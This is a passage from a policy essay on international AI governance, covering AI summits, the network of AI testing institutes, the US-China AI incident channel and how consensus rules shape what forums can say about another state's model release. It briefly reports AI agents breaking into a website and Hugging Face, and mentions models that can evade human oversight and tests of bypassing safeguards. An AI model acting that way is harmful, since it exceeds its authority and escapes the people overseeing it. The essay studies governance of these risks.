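| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | About 60 countries and organisations |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | New Delhi Declaration | Nearly 90 countries and organisations |

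The summit series has no formal members, no secretariat and no founding text that sets out its purpose. Each host names its summit, sends the invitations, sets the agenda and leads the drafting of the declaration. Sharing these duties provides some continuity, since Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit and India co-chaired the one in Paris. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intended or not. They said that developers of these models had a particularly strong responsibility to make them safe, including through testing. They accepted that national approaches might differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The declaration therefore left release decisions with companies and their own governments.

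The summit came closest to influencing deployment decisions on its second day, at a smaller session without China. A group of mostly Western and allied governments and the leading developers agreed that governments should help test frontier models before and after deployment. The British chair recorded the outcome in a statement that nobody signed. Britain and the United States were setting up their AI institutes at the time, and the session gave both institutes some political backing when they asked companies for early access. The institutes later obtained that access through separate arrangements with each company.

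In Seoul, ministers made a more specific promise to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without mitigation, and to have proposals ready for the summit in France. Their examples included a model that gives real help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, and one that can evade human oversight. If governments had agreed on such thresholds, state B could have asked state A whether the model in the test case crossed one. But the Paris statement contains no thresholds. The only ones in use are those that developers wrote for themselves, several under commitments that sixteen companies made in Seoul.

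The French hosts wanted to talk about investment, jobs, energy use and AI in the public interest, with safety as only one topic among several. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the resulting statement. India then built its summit around "people, planet and progress", and gave most attention to how developing countries could get computing power, data and skills. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which launched voluntary projects such as a shared collection of tools for making AI systems trustworthy. Leading developers separately promised to publish aggregated data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in more languages.

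People who worry mainly about catastrophic risk often see this history as a decline. However, a focus on access may make the summits more valuable in general. Most of the countries that came to New Delhi have no frontier developer or AI institute, and many fear being left without the technology more than receiving it too early. A summit about withholding models offers them little, whereas one about access gives them a reason to attend, and governments have to attend before anyone there can persuade them of anything. This doesn't help much with release decisions, though, because the governments that host developers have faced less discussion of frontier risk at each successive summit, and a complaint like B's would now fall well outside the agenda.

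In parallel with the summits, the G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 under Japan's presidency. Two days before the Bletchley summit, it published a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code lists eleven actions for companies to apply voluntarily, including identifying and reducing risks before a model goes on the market. Since 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies that does policy research for its members, has collected companies' own reports on how they follow the code. Unlike the later summits, the G7 has a text that deals directly with conduct before release, but it is addressed to developers and gives no member a say over releases in another member's country.

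### The International AI Safety Report

The summits' most durable product is the International AI Safety Report, which assesses the scientific evidence about advanced AI. Governments at Bletchley asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of deep learning, to lead it. An interim version appeared in time for the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025, and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. About a hundred independent experts work on each full edition. Around thirty governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers control the content. UK AISI provides the secretariat.

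The report covers what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well the available safeguards work. It makes no policy recommendations, so governments that disagree about regulation can still support it, but the United States backed the first edition and not the second. The UN's newer scientific panel is also restricted from making policy recommendations.

Some of the second edition's findings are closely relevant to release decisions. The report concludes that nobody can recall open-weight models, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run them where no one is monitoring. It also records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. B could cite the findings on open-weight models to show that its worry was not peculiar to its own institute.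 A could reply, correctly, that findings about open-weight models in general don't establish how dangerous this one is.

Just before the first edition of the International AI Safety Report went to press, OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model that were well above earlier ones, and Bengio added a note about them. His team also published two shorter updates in autumn 2025 because a yearly report was falling behind the technology. But the team reviews existing evidence and does not run its own tests, so it couldn't examine A's model in May. It could describe the model in its next edition, months after the weights had spread.

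### The network of AI institutes

The institutes can run tests, so their network looks like a better place to take a finding about a particular model. Ten governments and the EU announced in Seoul that they intended to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, which has several of the leading open-weight developers, is not a member.

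The network is based on a short, legally non-binding mission statement from the San Francisco meeting. Its institutes meet alongside other events, usually large machine-learning conferences, where the researchers they want to consult are already gathering. The United States convened the first meeting, and the United Kingdom is now the Network Coordinator. The coordinator organises work and drafts documents, but has no authority over other members' tests or their governments.

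#### What the institutes tested together

The network has run three joint testing exercises. For the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta had published in July. Institutes tested the model's general academic knowledge, its ability to answer from a supplied text without inventing things, and its performance in several languages. They wanted to know whether their results would match, and found that small differences in method could change the scores. This modest result is useful because a developer can dismiss an unwelcome finding as an artefact if two institutes get different scores from the same model for technical reasons.

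Singapore led the second exercise, on safeguards in different languages. Participants tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Another language model and human reviewers each rated the answers. Safeguards held up better in some languages and for some harms than for others, and the model's ratings did not always match the reviewers'. A developer that tested its model only in English could have missed some of these weaknesses, so countries with other languages have good reason to run their own tests.

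The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks rather than only answering questions. Singapore led work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led work on cybersecurity. Agent tests are harder to standardise because an agent can approach a task in many ways and may fail because a tool breaks rather than because the model lacks the skill. The participants said they were mainly studying how to run such tests, not what the results showed about the models.

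None of these exercises was a check before release. The first two used models that anyone could already download. The institutes could therefore publish everything they learned without asking a developer's permission, which is probably one reason they chose such models, but their results came too late to affect the releases.

#### A new name and a narrower purpose

In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the pace of AI development and the group's long-term priorities. Members confirmed the new name at a meeting in San Diego, and a press release announced it the following week.

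The change followed similar ones at home. Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US institute became CAISI that June, also losing the word "safety". NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from the American standards agency that houses CAISI, credits CAISI with founding the network in November 2024, when the centre still had its old name and a different mandate. NIST says the United States participates to support technical practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The British announcement describes the network's mission as building trust. The network has no charter, so each government can describe its purpose differently.

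One could take the episode as evidence that the most powerful member controls a body that has no charter. The United States changed its view of AI safety after an election, and within a year the network had a new name that suited that view. A treaty organisation with safety written into its objectives would have needed an amendment to make the same change, and some members might have refused to ratify it. But the United States might have left such an organisation. The looser arrangement kept American testers, who are close to most of the leading developers, talking to the other members.

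The network has probably lost less in practice than its new name suggests, because the institutes' joint tests had already concentrated on methods. But the word "safety" gave a reason for measuring and implied that somebody should act on a bad result. A measurement network can do its job by publishing an accurate score, whatever the developer then does with the model.

#### Principles and best practice

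Members published their first agreed principles in February 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas on which they agree. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, and report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work. They should match the test to its purpose, which may be to measure a model's best possible performance or its performance in ordinary use. The other points cover quality checks, separate reporting of each test, summaries that non-specialists can follow, statements of uncertainty, and attention to different languages and cultures.

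Few people would object to any of this. The five open questions are more revealing:

- Should an evaluation rest on a risk model, meaning an account of how the measured ability could lead to harm in the real world?
- What should evaluators test first when money, staff and time are short?
- Which findings and methods should they share, and which would help an attacker?
- How flexible should report templates be?
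- How should they test whole AI systems, with their tools and safeguards, rather than models alone?

The question about risk models matters most when deciding whether to release a model. A score on a hacking test doesn't by itself show that publishing the weights would endanger a power station. Someone also has to work out who would use the model, which systems they would attack, and what defenders could do in the meantime. Institutes that haven't agreed whether to do this analysis can agree on a score and still disagree about the release.

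Three institutes have since published papers on the open questions, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. Singapore's institute explains how to build tests that resemble real interaction with a whole system. Canada's argues for as much openness as possible, but says evaluators should withhold dangerous material, such as cyber test data or details of how to bypass a model's safeguards. France's advises evaluators with limited resources to ask first what decision the work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change the next step. This is the closest the network's published advice comes to addressing release decisions, because an institute that followed it would have to ask the developer before testing what kind of result would lead the developer to delay release.

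The network completed its first guidance document in July 2026, when members met in Seoul alongside another machine-learning conference. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is written for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test AI for businesses and governments. It covers existing automated tests, such as multiple-choice questions or open-ended answers graded by another model. It explains how to choose a suitable test, check whether the model saw the questions during training, and compare an automated grader's judgements with people's. The longest advice is on capability elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do. An evaluator who uses a clumsy prompt may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless, but adjusting everything to fit a single test may lead them to overestimate the model. *Best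 Practice* therefore advises evaluators to document each change and its effect, so that others can judge whether the test was fair.

The document excludes tests of safeguards and agents, measurements of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful, and the interpretation of results. It therefore leaves out most of what state B would need and nearly every part of the dispute between B's institute and the developer. Members plan to work on agents next.

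The network could still help B informally. If A's institute also belongs, the two teams probably know each other and have compared methods before. B's testers could send A's testers their logs on 2 May, withholding the attack method if necessary, and A's testers could try to reproduce the result with whatever access the developer allows. A's government would find it much harder to dismiss confirmation from its own experts than a complaint from abroad. However, the network's rules don't require A's institute to do this, and A's ministers could tell it not to.

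### The United States and China

The network does not include China, so the US and China, which have the strongest AI industries, have needed a separate channel. Their officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, in the newsletter Geopolitechs, the meeting produced no joint statement, project or rules. Each side published its own account. The US officials raised what they saw as misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese officials objected to US restrictions on AI chips.

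The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, while the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one, with support from technical ministries. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between technical experts on one side and political and foreign-policy officials on the other. Geopolitechs attributes the mismatch to different purposes, with China treating the talks largely as a way to stabilize the wider relationship and Washington treating them as risk management.

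In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, which was the main written result of that period. Geopolitechs reports that after Trump returned to office, his administration showed little interest in reviving the safety talks and concentrated on chips.

Interest returned in 2026, partly because of new models. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, they agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had just described Anthropic's Mythos as a sudden jump in capability, said the two countries would draw up a protocol on best practices to keep such models away from non-state actors. Trump was less enthusiastic, telling an interviewer that it was hard to put up guardrails while the two countries were competing, though he wanted some. The dialogue has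 had less effect on any model's release than the release of Mythos had on the dialogue.

The pressure grew when AI agents built on OpenAI's models took over a German website in the spring and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that Washington wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and had suggested that American and Chinese laboratories "police themselves" and share information. It also worried about a future Chinese model as capable as Mythos, and about Chinese companies training their models on the output of American ones. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, told Chen that the Chinese side had asked whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. So each government was willing to bring up the other's domestic AI industry in private talks,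 although China has long publicly insisted on non-interference.

However, neither the US nor China was asking for strict rules. At a G20 meeting in early September, China signed the US-backed Carolina Principles, which discourage countries from making AI-specific regulations. A forum without a charter, such as the G20, can coordinate governments against restrictions on deployment as easily as in favour of them.

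#### The September agreement

In Manhattan on 20 September, Bessent presented Chinese officials with a proposal for a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, adds that the proposal excluded chip export controls. Leaving them out was sensible if the aim was a quick agreement, because a dispute over chips could have taken up all the available time.

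Trump and Xi accepted the idea at their Washington summit a few days later. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the countries "established" a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, but only "agreed to establish" a channel for incidents. China's foreign ministry described the outcome in similar terms but called the dialogue the China-US AI Dialogue, while the White House used the term "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The dialogue has no staff of its own, and its only founding documents are the two governments' accounts of the meeting.

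Neither account defines an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the word covers a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. Specialists who spoke in October to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, gave different answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Officials might use the channel every few weeks under Triolo's version but could go years without using it under Chan's.

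Triolo also pointed out that each government must first learn of an incident itself. Each would need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but there is no comprehensive federal equivalent, so the US government might have nothing to pass on until a company volunteered the information. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* concludes more broadly that leaders' support "produces a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can test models, set thresholds and follow up.

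By mid-November the channel had still not begun to operate. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the two sides were relying mostly on direct contact between senior officials. This may work for a crisis large enough to reach a minister, but it is less suitable for the first signs of one, which may be no more than unusual network traffic overnight.

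Even a working channel would have little effect on releases. It is meant to stop an accident, or a misunderstanding about one, from becoming a security crisis, so it deals with things that have already gone wrong. A developer's plan to publish weights next month is not an incident under any of the definitions above. If A and B had such a channel, B could use it in May only by arguing that the finding itself was an incident, and A could disagree. The channel would not help third countries either. Two of the foreign victims of OpenAI's agents in 2026 were in Germany and Australia, and neither country would be part of it.

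#### Testing before release, and Shenzhen

One part of the agenda concerns deployment. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the United States expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" with China. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

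Such an exchange could be worthwhile because China concentrates on the content of chatbots' answers and the US government on cyber capabilities, so each has methods the other could borrow. But sharing methods is a much smaller step than sharing results, and smaller still compared with promising to delay a model that fails. Sharing methods while keeping the useful parts secret is also awkward, because a good test for dangerous hacking ability shows a rival which abilities the tester thinks matter. The White House hasn't published its own testing framework even for Americans.

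Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting amid new American restrictions on chips. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account of the talks includes a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. The state news agency Xinhua reported Xi's view that the countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

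Bessent later made the most specific claim. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports an interview in which he said both presidents had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is much less firmly documented. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. An unwritten understanding can still restrain two leaders who want good relations, but it is hard to see how it would restrain their successors or generals who weren't at the talks.

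Trump's own remarks were vaguer. He said that he and Xi both thought some minimal safeguards for AI would be a good thing. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports that, when asked what the safeguards would consist of, he said the two had not discussed definitions. The incident channel has needed one of those definitions since September. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

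## How decision by consensus shapes what a forum can say

A dialogue between two governments produces a text when both accept it. Larger forums mostly decide by consensus, so one member can't get a joint statement about another member's AI release unless that other member lets it pass. The rule also affects texts that nobody blocks, because drafters know from the start who could block them.

### Consensus, unanimity and a chair's summary

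A forum reaches consensus without a vote if no state formally objects. UN legal opinions collected by UNCITRAL (2007), the UN's commission on trade law, show that a state can count as agreeing even if it dislikes the text and puts its reservations on record. It can also announce that it is taking no part, in which case the chair treats it as absent. In 1987, France let the commission recommend a draft convention by consensus while complaining that the draft's shortcomings would discourage states from joining.

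In a unanimous vote, nobody votes against the text, so each state must support it or openly abstain. Under majority voting, a text passes despite the losing side's objections. A chair's summary needs nobody's agreement and commits nobody, because it is the chair's own account of the discussion. The G20 finance ministers' meeting in Bengaluru in February 2023 ended with a chair's summary because Russia and China rejected two paragraphs about the war in Ukraine. The Indian chair published the paragraphs and noted in a footnote that every member except those two had agreed to them.

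Some international bodies prefer consensus but can vote without it, while others can act only by consensus. In the UN General Assembly, any member can demand a vote, but one objector can't block a decision alone. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the draft Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that could adopt it only by consensus. Mexico proposed adopting it anyway, arguing that the UN had no established definition of consensus, but Russia disagreed (*What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?*). The treaty's supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3. The AI summits and the institute network have no such assembly where supporters could put a blocked text to a vote, and official accounts don't give WAICO's voting rule.

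Where a forum can decide only by consensus, every participant holds a veto, including the state whose conduct is under discussion, and that state can use its veto without arguing about the substance. Van den Bossche (2025), a former chair of the appeal body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), gives an example in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*. Venezuela had asked for a WTO panel to examine American trade restrictions against it. The United States objected to the agenda of the meeting that would have set up the panel, and Venezuela didn't get one.

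### Two simple models

Suppose five states, including A and B, are negotiating a text on open weights. Its strictness can range from 0 (no text at all) to 10 (a ban on publishing the weights of any frontier model). Each state will accept any text up to its own maximum strictness. The numbers are invented.

| State | Highest acceptable strictness | What a text at that level asks for |
|---|---|---|
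| A | 1 | Developers take safety seriously |
| C | 4 | Developers test a model before publishing its weights |
| D | 6 | Developers also let a second institute check any finding of serious danger before they publish |
| E | 7 | Governments ask a developer to wait while institutes disagree about a finding |
| B | 9 | Governments forbid publication of a model that an institute finds dangerous |

Under consensus, the strictest text that can pass is 1, the minimum of the five limits. Under majority voting it is 6, the median, because B, D and E all accept it. If B's envoys persuaded C to raise its limit from 4 to 8, the majority text would rise to 7, but the consensus text would stay at 1 unless A raised its own limit. A sixth member could lower the minimum but never raise it, which is a problem for anyone who wants a forum to be both inclusive and strict.

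The second model concerns the size of the forum. If each of *n* states accepts a text with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that no state objects is 0.95 to the power *n*. That is about 60% for 10 states, the size of the institute network, 23% for the 29 states that signed the WAICO agreement on the first day, and 0.005% for the UN's 193. With majority voting, 10 such states would pass the text more than 99.9% of the time. For 193 states to have a 50% chance of consensus, each would have to accept with a probability of about 99.6%.

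### What the models leave out

The General Assembly adopts most of its resolutions without a vote, including its first on AI, which the United States proposed in March 2024 and more than 120 states co-sponsored. The second model is therefore inaccurate, since it implies that the Assembly would almost never agree on anything.

Consensus is easier to reach than the number of states suggests, partly because states don't decide independently. Many follow a regional group or a powerful ally. If 193 states decided in ten blocs, they would be roughly as likely to agree as ten independent states. Negotiators also keep changing the text until the objections stop. They may drop a paragraph, or offer a reluctant government something it wants elsewhere.

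A state can also block an agreement to press an unrelated grievance. In 2024, 126 WTO members asked to add to the organisation's rules an investment agreement that would bind only them. India objected, partly on principle, because not every member had approved the negotiations, and partly because it wanted older issues that matter to developing countries settled first. The 126 could not outvote India because the WTO's founding treaty allows members to add such agreements only by consensus (South Centre, *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*, 2026).

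Vague wording also helps negotiators reach consensus. In the first model, a text is a single number, but negotiators can choose words that A reads as 1 and B reads as 5. The 2025 Paris summit statement stressed "the need for a global reflection" covering safety, innovation, linguistic diversity and many other topics (quoted by Computer Weekly). It is hard to imagine an AI release that would contradict this statement. The institute network's agreed principles are more precise, but they concern testing methods, where its members have less to lose.

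A government that blocks a text alone also has to explain itself to its partners and its press, so it will often let through something it dislikes. It doesn't even have to abstain, because silence counts as consent. What governments will accept can also change. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. For open-weight models, that crisis could well come after the weights have been released.

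### The Paris refusals and the Wassenaar deadlock

By CSIS's count, 61 countries and regional blocs signed the Paris summit statement in February 2025 (*France’s AI Action Summit*). The United Kingdom and the United States refused, apparently for opposite reasons. A British spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the text but found it unclear on the practice of global governance and too weak on national security (Silicon UK, *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*). The United States gave no official reason, though Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*).

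Reporters asked whether Britain was simply following the United States, which a government source denied. If the British explanation was sincere, the first model needs a correction, because states can reject a text for being too weak as well as too strong. Diluting a text to keep the most reluctant participant may therefore lose the most demanding one. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, criticised the refusal the same day in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), but the government evidently thought such criticism bearable.

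Neither refusal stopped the statement, because the French hosts had invited countries to sign it and did not need them all to agree. Open signature removes the veto, but in this case the country with most of the leading developers did not sign.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996 on a non-binding document, decides by consensus, so any of its 42 member states can block a decision. Members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses), then control exports of these under their own laws. Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used its veto to keep new items off the lists, including quantum technology and equipment for making advanced chips, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*.

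Members have still agreed on some changes to the lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports changes to the entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, and parachutes and paragliders. The Arrangement's deliberations are confidential, so most of what outsiders know about the vetoes comes from governments that oppose Russia. It would be unfair to blame the consensus rule for the quarrel, since the same members regularly updated the lists under it before 2022, while they still wanted similar things.

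### Ways round a veto

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), adopted "consensus minus one" in Prague in January 1992 so that it could act without the consent of a state responsible for "clear, gross and uncorrected" violations of its commitments. It may take only political steps, and only outside that state's territory. According to OSCE's *Serbia and Montenegro suspended as a participating State*, the organisation has used the exception once, when it suspended Yugoslavia, by then reduced to Serbia and Montenegro, on 8 July 1992 over attacks on Bosnia. Yugoslavia returned only in November 2000. In a protest that the United Nations circulated, Yugoslavia complained of losing its say on crises in its own territory.

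Ukraine called for Russia's suspension in June 2022 (SHR Monitor), but Russia kept its seat. The exception to consensus sets aside only one state's objection, and Belarus could also object. Another OSCE procedure, the Moscow Mechanism of 1991, is easier to use because it leads to a report instead of a penalty. Ten states can send an expert to examine a serious threat to human rights commitments without the consent of the state concerned. Seventeen states did so over Belarus in September 2020. Belarus refused to cooperate, but the expert still reported within two months.

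The WTO uses reverse consensus to settle disputes. Members set up a panel, and later adopt its report, unless everyone present objects. Blocking a report would require even the winning side to object, so adoption is practically automatic. Under the trade system before 1995, the losing state could block a report. Governments accepted the change as part of a large package of trade agreements, knowing that independent panellists would judge each complaint.

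Members have set up hundreds of panels under this rule. But adopting an agenda and appointing appeal judges still require ordinary consensus, and the United States has blocked the appointments for years. Van den Bossche records that in April 2025, 130 members proposed starting the appointment process for the 86th time, and the United States objected again. The appeal body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A state that loses before a panel can now leave the case unresolved by appealing to a body with no judges.

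Opt-outs let a group adopt a rule without applying it to members that don't want it. In the OECD, a member that abstains doesn't block a decision and isn't bound by it. The World Health Organization's health regulations bind all its members except those that reject them in time, and the United States rejected a set of amendments this way in July 2025. Opt-outs suit rules that are useful even when some states don't take part. If one country refuses to report disease outbreaks, for example, the others still benefit from each other's reports.

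Willing states can also go ahead as a coalition, as most Wassenaar members did in response to the deadlock. The United States introduced its own controls on quantum computers and chip-making tools in September 2024. To encourage others to do the same, it waived its licence requirement for exports of these items to countries with equivalent controls (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies*, 2024). Seven EU states, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, adopted national lists, which could differ in wording and coverage.

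A common EU list took longer, because the Commission may add only items that member states have accepted as commitments, for instance through the Wassenaar Arrangement. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) met this condition because all the member states had told the Commission in May 2025 that they had accepted the extra controls, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", although the Arrangement itself had never adopted them. The EU list took effect in November 2025 and a similar British one in December (EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*).

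So a coalition bypassed the veto in about three years. Its members already had export-control laws and included the main makers of the equipment, advantages that an AI coalition might lack.

### The case for consensus

Defenders of consensus argue that it protects weaker countries. At the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, votes depend largely on economic weight. In the WTO, any of the 166 members can block a decision, and African, Caribbean and Pacific countries value that rule. *WTO* (Kanth, 2026) reports that developing countries called it "non-negotiable" in July 2026. Their worry about losing it is reasonable, though a small country that blocked the same decision 86 times would probably come under pressure that the United States can ignore.

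A second argument for consensus is that states comply better with what they have accepted. Van den Bossche thinks a minority is unlikely to obey a majority decision that goes against its vital interests, and this is surely right. But high compliance with consensus texts is weak evidence for the consensus rule, because texts that everyone accepts often require little. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that, with treaties in general, states often comply because a treaty requires only a small departure from what they would have done anyway. Acceptance doesn't guarantee compliance either, as the fate of the risk thresholds promised in Seoul shows.

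The third argument is that a veto keeps major powers from leaving a forum. Russia has stayed in both Wassenaar and the OSCE. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* found no significant effort during 2025 to dismantle the export-control bodies, which suggests that many states still find them useful. But a veto didn't stop the United States from twice leaving the Paris climate agreement, whose parties decide by consensus. A majority can also gain something, such as the UN's scientific panel on AI, by outvoting a major power.

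Keeping A present matters more for a release decision than for an assessment of published research, because only the developer or A's government can hold back the files before 1 June. Outsiders can write a report on open-weight models without A's help.

### The test case with A in the room

Suppose the forum consists of the five states in the first model. Under consensus, A could keep the release off the agenda. If it allowed the discussion, the strictest text all five could accept would be that developers should take safety seriously, and A's developer would claim that it already does. B might prefer no text, because A could cite a mild one as proof that the forum had examined the release and found nothing wrong.

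A majority vote would produce a text at level 6, calling for a second institute to check the finding before publication. This would suit the dispute well because the developer thinks B's institute has exaggerated. A second test might prove the developer right, so it could accept the request without admitting anything. A could still ignore the vote unless the forum's founding treaty made it binding.

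Consensus minus one would help less than one might expect. C, D and E would still have to agree with B, so the text would be limited to C's level, 4, and the developer has already let outsiders test the model. B would also struggle to meet the OSCE's condition for using it, since A hasn't clearly violated any commitment.

If the forum applied reverse consensus to B's own proposal, a ban at level 9 would pass unless B itself objected, and no government would join a forum where any member could dictate the result. A more plausible version would follow the WTO and apply the rule to an independent report. B would request a joint test, which A could not block, and the forum would automatically adopt the testers' findings. The testers would need access to the unreleased model and would have to work far faster than trade panels, which usually take more than a year.

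An opt-out would let the majority adopt its text without binding A. Developers in B, D and E would then have to wait for a second test, while A's developer published on schedule. The opt-out fails here because the benefit depends almost entirely on A taking part.

The dispute could be made public by the middle of May in two ways without changing any rules. B could publish a statement with D and E asking for the second test. Alternatively, unless A held the chair that year, a sympathetic chair could issue a summary recording B's finding and the number of members that wanted it checked. Neither would oblige A to do anything, and A could answer that other governments have no business commenting on a lawful release inside its borders.

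## What non-interference forbids and what it leaves open

A government that objects to others commenting on its affairs may be appealing to either of two principles. Non-intervention is a rule of international law that forbids a state to coerce another in matters the other may decide freely. Non-interference is a wider political norm against meddling in another state's internal affairs, or even passing judgement on them, and it is much stronger in Southeast Asia than in Europe. The objection sounds like a legal one, whichever principle the government has in mind. A state that ignores the political norm may lose goodwill, but it breaks the legal rule only if it also coerces another state.

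### The legal rule

People often cite Article 2(7) of the UN Charter, although it restricts the United Nations and not its individual members. Under it, nothing in the Charter authorises the UN "to intervene in matters which are essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". The exception is enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which lets the Security Council order sanctions or authorise force once it has found a threat to the peace. The target of such measures can't object that the matter is domestic.

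The Charter doesn't define a threat to the peace, and the Council has read the term broadly. In 2004 it used Chapter VII to oblige every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. In 2014 it called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. It could probably say the same of a model that can shut down power grids, if no permanent member vetoed the resolution.

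The non-intervention rule between states comes from custom, meaning what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. Lawyers usually look for its wording in the UN General Assembly's 1970 *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations and Co-operation*, in which members recalled their duty to refrain from "military, political, economic or any other form of coercion" against another state's independence or territory. Under the declaration, no state or group of states has the right to intervene in another state's affairs, so a forum's members can't escape the rule by acting together.

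The leading case is Nicaragua's suit against the United States, which in the early 1980s armed and paid the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and laid mines in Nicaraguan harbours. The International Court of Justice (1986) identified two elements of unlawful intervention. The act must bear on a matter that the target state may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy, and it must use coercion, which the judges called the "very essence" of prohibited intervention. Advice on another country's tax policy does not meet this test because it is not coercive. Pressure on a government to stop a genocide may well be coercive, but it does not meet the test either, because states may not lawfully commit genocide.

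American support for the contras met both conditions. Nicaragua also complained that the United States had put economic pressure on it by stopping aid, cutting its sugar quota by 90% and, in May 1985, banning all trade between the two countries. The International Court of Justice did not consider these measures a breach of the non-intervention rule, and gave no reasons, but it found that the trade ban violated a 1956 commercial treaty between the two countries. An act that the general rule allows can therefore still breach a specific treaty commitment.

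### How the reserved domain shrinks

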